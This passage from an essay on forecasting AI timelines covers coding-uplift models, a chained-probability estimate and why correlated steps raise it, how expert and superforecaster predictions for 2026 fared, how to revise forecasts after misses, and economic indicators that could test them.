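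In August the group began to rely less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines three methods, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The modellers give uplift the most weight because they have a better idea of the uplift an automated coder would bring than of its time horizon.

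In the simplest version of this method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. The subtraction is there because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. If uplift is now U and uplift minus one doubles every D months, uplift reaches 20 after

D × log₂(19 / (U − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's median estimates, an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, give 21 months. The other rows use figures that the update discusses but does not adopt.

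| Basis | Uplift now | Doubling time | Automated coder, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey | 4 | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2 | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for uplift | 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

A three-year range is much narrower than a 21-year one, but it depends on figures that nobody has measured well. The lower bound comes from METR's second trial with programmers, which probably understated AI's benefit, and the survey figure comes from employees' own estimates, which are probably too high.

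Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all three methods and they use the same assumptions about future computing power. The modellers admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Two of them also adjust the model's results because they don't fully trust it. Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Eli Lifland moves his forecasts later to allow for unnoticed mistakes. He did the same with the model behind *AI 2027*, which put a similar milestone in December 2028, while his own median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

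All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow it down should expect later dates, even if they accept every number in the model.

### Chained probabilities

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders identified ten steps that would all have to succeed for AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of a person. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

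| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies massively expand chip and power production | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a serious delay | 90% |
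| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

No step looks hopeless, and most look more likely than not, but multiplying many moderate probabilities gives a tiny one. Small errors in the same direction multiply too. Halving the chance of failure at every step, so that a 60% chance of success becomes 80% and a 90% chance becomes 95%, raises the result from 0.4% to 12%.

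Critics object that the steps are correlated. If researchers invent algorithms good enough for all human work, AI can probably help to design cheaper chips and better robots, which makes the later steps much more likely. For this reason, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made each estimate conditional on the success of earlier steps. But it is hard to judge a fifth step as if four difficult ones had already succeeded, and people tend to give a number too close to the one they would give without that assumption.

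The five technical steps show how much this can matter. Their probabilities have a geometric mean of about 40%, and five independent steps at 40% each have a 1% chance of all succeeding. Now suppose there is a one-in-three chance that AI research goes extremely well, in which case each step has a 90% chance. Otherwise each has a 15% chance. Viewed separately, every step still has a 40% chance:

⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.15 = 0.4

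But the chance that all five succeed is now

⅓ × 0.9⁵ + ⅔ × 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.20

That is about 20 times as high. The correct conditional probabilities in this example are 40%, 71%, 86%, 89% and 90%, because each success makes it more likely that research is going extremely well. With the other five steps unchanged, the final result is about 7%.

A chain can also be too strict. A war might delay AI by three years without pushing it past 2043, and AI might not need to learn faster than a person if one copy can pass on what it has learned to all the others. Running costs also now seem less of an obstacle than the 16% estimate implies. The bioinformatics program that Claude rebuilt cost about $3 for each hour an engineer would have needed, even on the shortest estimate of those hours, although this was one well-defined software job rather than nearly all valuable work.

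The method's main advantage is that a reader who rejects the 0.4% estimate has to say which steps were given too low a probability. Because this definition requires cheap robots, AI could transform office work well before meeting it.

Even someone who finds the chain persuasive should hesitate to adopt its result. Suppose we give it 80% of our confidence and give the rest to a model that puts the chance at 30%. Our overall probability is

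0.8 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.06

or 6%, about 16 times the chain's own figure. Justifying a probability below 1% takes near-certainty that the method is right, as well as a calculation that produces a small number.

### How capability forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, at least on tests with clear answers. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three widely used tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

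The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, its experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That measurement already exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours, and METR's November results suggest that the time horizon has now passed the experts' median too.

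The experts' longer-range answers fit poorly with their short-range ones. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching 3.4 hours by December meant doubling about every seven months. Yet their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which would require each doubling after December to take at least two and a half years. It may be that no single expert gave both answers, and some may have expected METR's test to run out of hard tasks. But as a group they forecast a sharp slowdown that had not appeared in the data.

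Mathematics produced a bigger surprise. LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Claude helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. This result alone doesn't show that the experts were badly wrong, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, but it came four years before their deadline.

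Some forecasts have also been too high. In a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was too low for a test of hacking ability but too high for how much the public would care about AI. Kokotajlo was among those who expected faster progress on a test of AI research than occurred, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The project estimates that progress has run at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

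Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are unusually useful because she gave probabilities for different kinds of work. In January she chose one task in each of five fields that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Field | 80% forecast | 20% forecast |
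|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one: not done |
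| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, we would expect AI to do about four tasks in the first column and one in the second by 31 December. By August it had done roughly three in the first and one in the second. Cotra estimates that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the differences between fields are more informative than the average. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecast, while progress in logistics and video was about on schedule.

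### What to change after a miss

Cotra's January forecast of time horizons shows how easy it is to overcorrect. Her median for the year was 24 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. She then raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. If her January forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with its 80th percentile at 40 hours, it gave only about a 1% chance of a time horizon over 100 hours.

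At the current doubling time, the time horizon of a working week that METR reported in November would reach roughly 50 hours by the end of December. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but the January forecast now looks too low by an ordinary margin, and the revision looks too high. Since the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, widening the forecast's range would have been a better response than quadrupling its median.

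Several forecasting errors in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a forecaster who reasoned this way. The forecaster changed their view only slightly after two models beat expectations, because some releases will always be better than average. They changed it more when the next models also beat expectations, and when agents completed software projects that would take people months.

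Public mood is a worse guide than either. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and said two months later that he had never felt so far behind. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily throughout.

A forecaster should also change only the part of the forecast that failed. Cotra did not automatically raise her probability that AI would soon take over all AI research, because she had picked milestones that were easy to specify, and AI has an advantage on such tasks. Faster progress in mathematics is better evidence about how soon AI will master programming than about how soon it will be able to plan a wedding.

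Forecasts of economic effects need a separate correction, if any. When LEAP repeated part of Karger and colleagues' survey in February 2026, its economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the original sample, yet their median growth forecast to 2030 was still 2.5%. The two samples were different people, but the unchanged forecast is consistent with the economists' own assumptions, because moving ten percentage points of probability to a scenario with about one point more growth raises the average by only 0.1 points.

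Events have not yet contradicted the economists, although their forecast runs to the end of 2029. Flat productivity is mainly a reason for forecasters who thought AI would have raised growth by now to expect slower effects, and even they need not lower their estimate of AI's abilities.

### Making a forecast that can fail

The safest way to combine models is to average their probabilities for the same event by the same date. Suppose three models give a 90%, 60% and 10% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2029. With equal weights, the average is 53%, which leaves a real chance of both an early and a late arrival. Using only the middle model would give a similar number but hide how much the answer depends on the method. Averaging helps most when the models rely on different evidence. Extending a single trend can give absurd results. Wiblin notes that if Anthropic's revenue had kept growing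 at its early 2026 rate, it would have been as large as the world economy by early 2028.

Each forecast should also be reported with its conditions. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every office occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, so the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2057.

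Forecasters should also name in advance the evidence that would change their minds. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), specialists and superforecasters said they would change their forecasts considerably if AI beat people at month-long research projects, but not if it beat them at a test of day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027.

Karger and colleagues' survey can serve as a source of such indicators. These are the economists' median forecasts for 2030:

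| Indicator | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours in which people use generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of American electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

Electricity use and AI-assisted working hours are about three times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, while a recession could easily outweigh the differences in the other two measures. Working hours are the better measure of usefulness, since companies can use electricity to train models that few people end up using. An economist who expects rapid progress to raise growth could commit now to a figure for AI-assisted hours in 2028 and the growth rate that should follow if it is reached. If hours reached that figure but growth fell short, the error would be in the forecast of AI's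 effects, not its spread.
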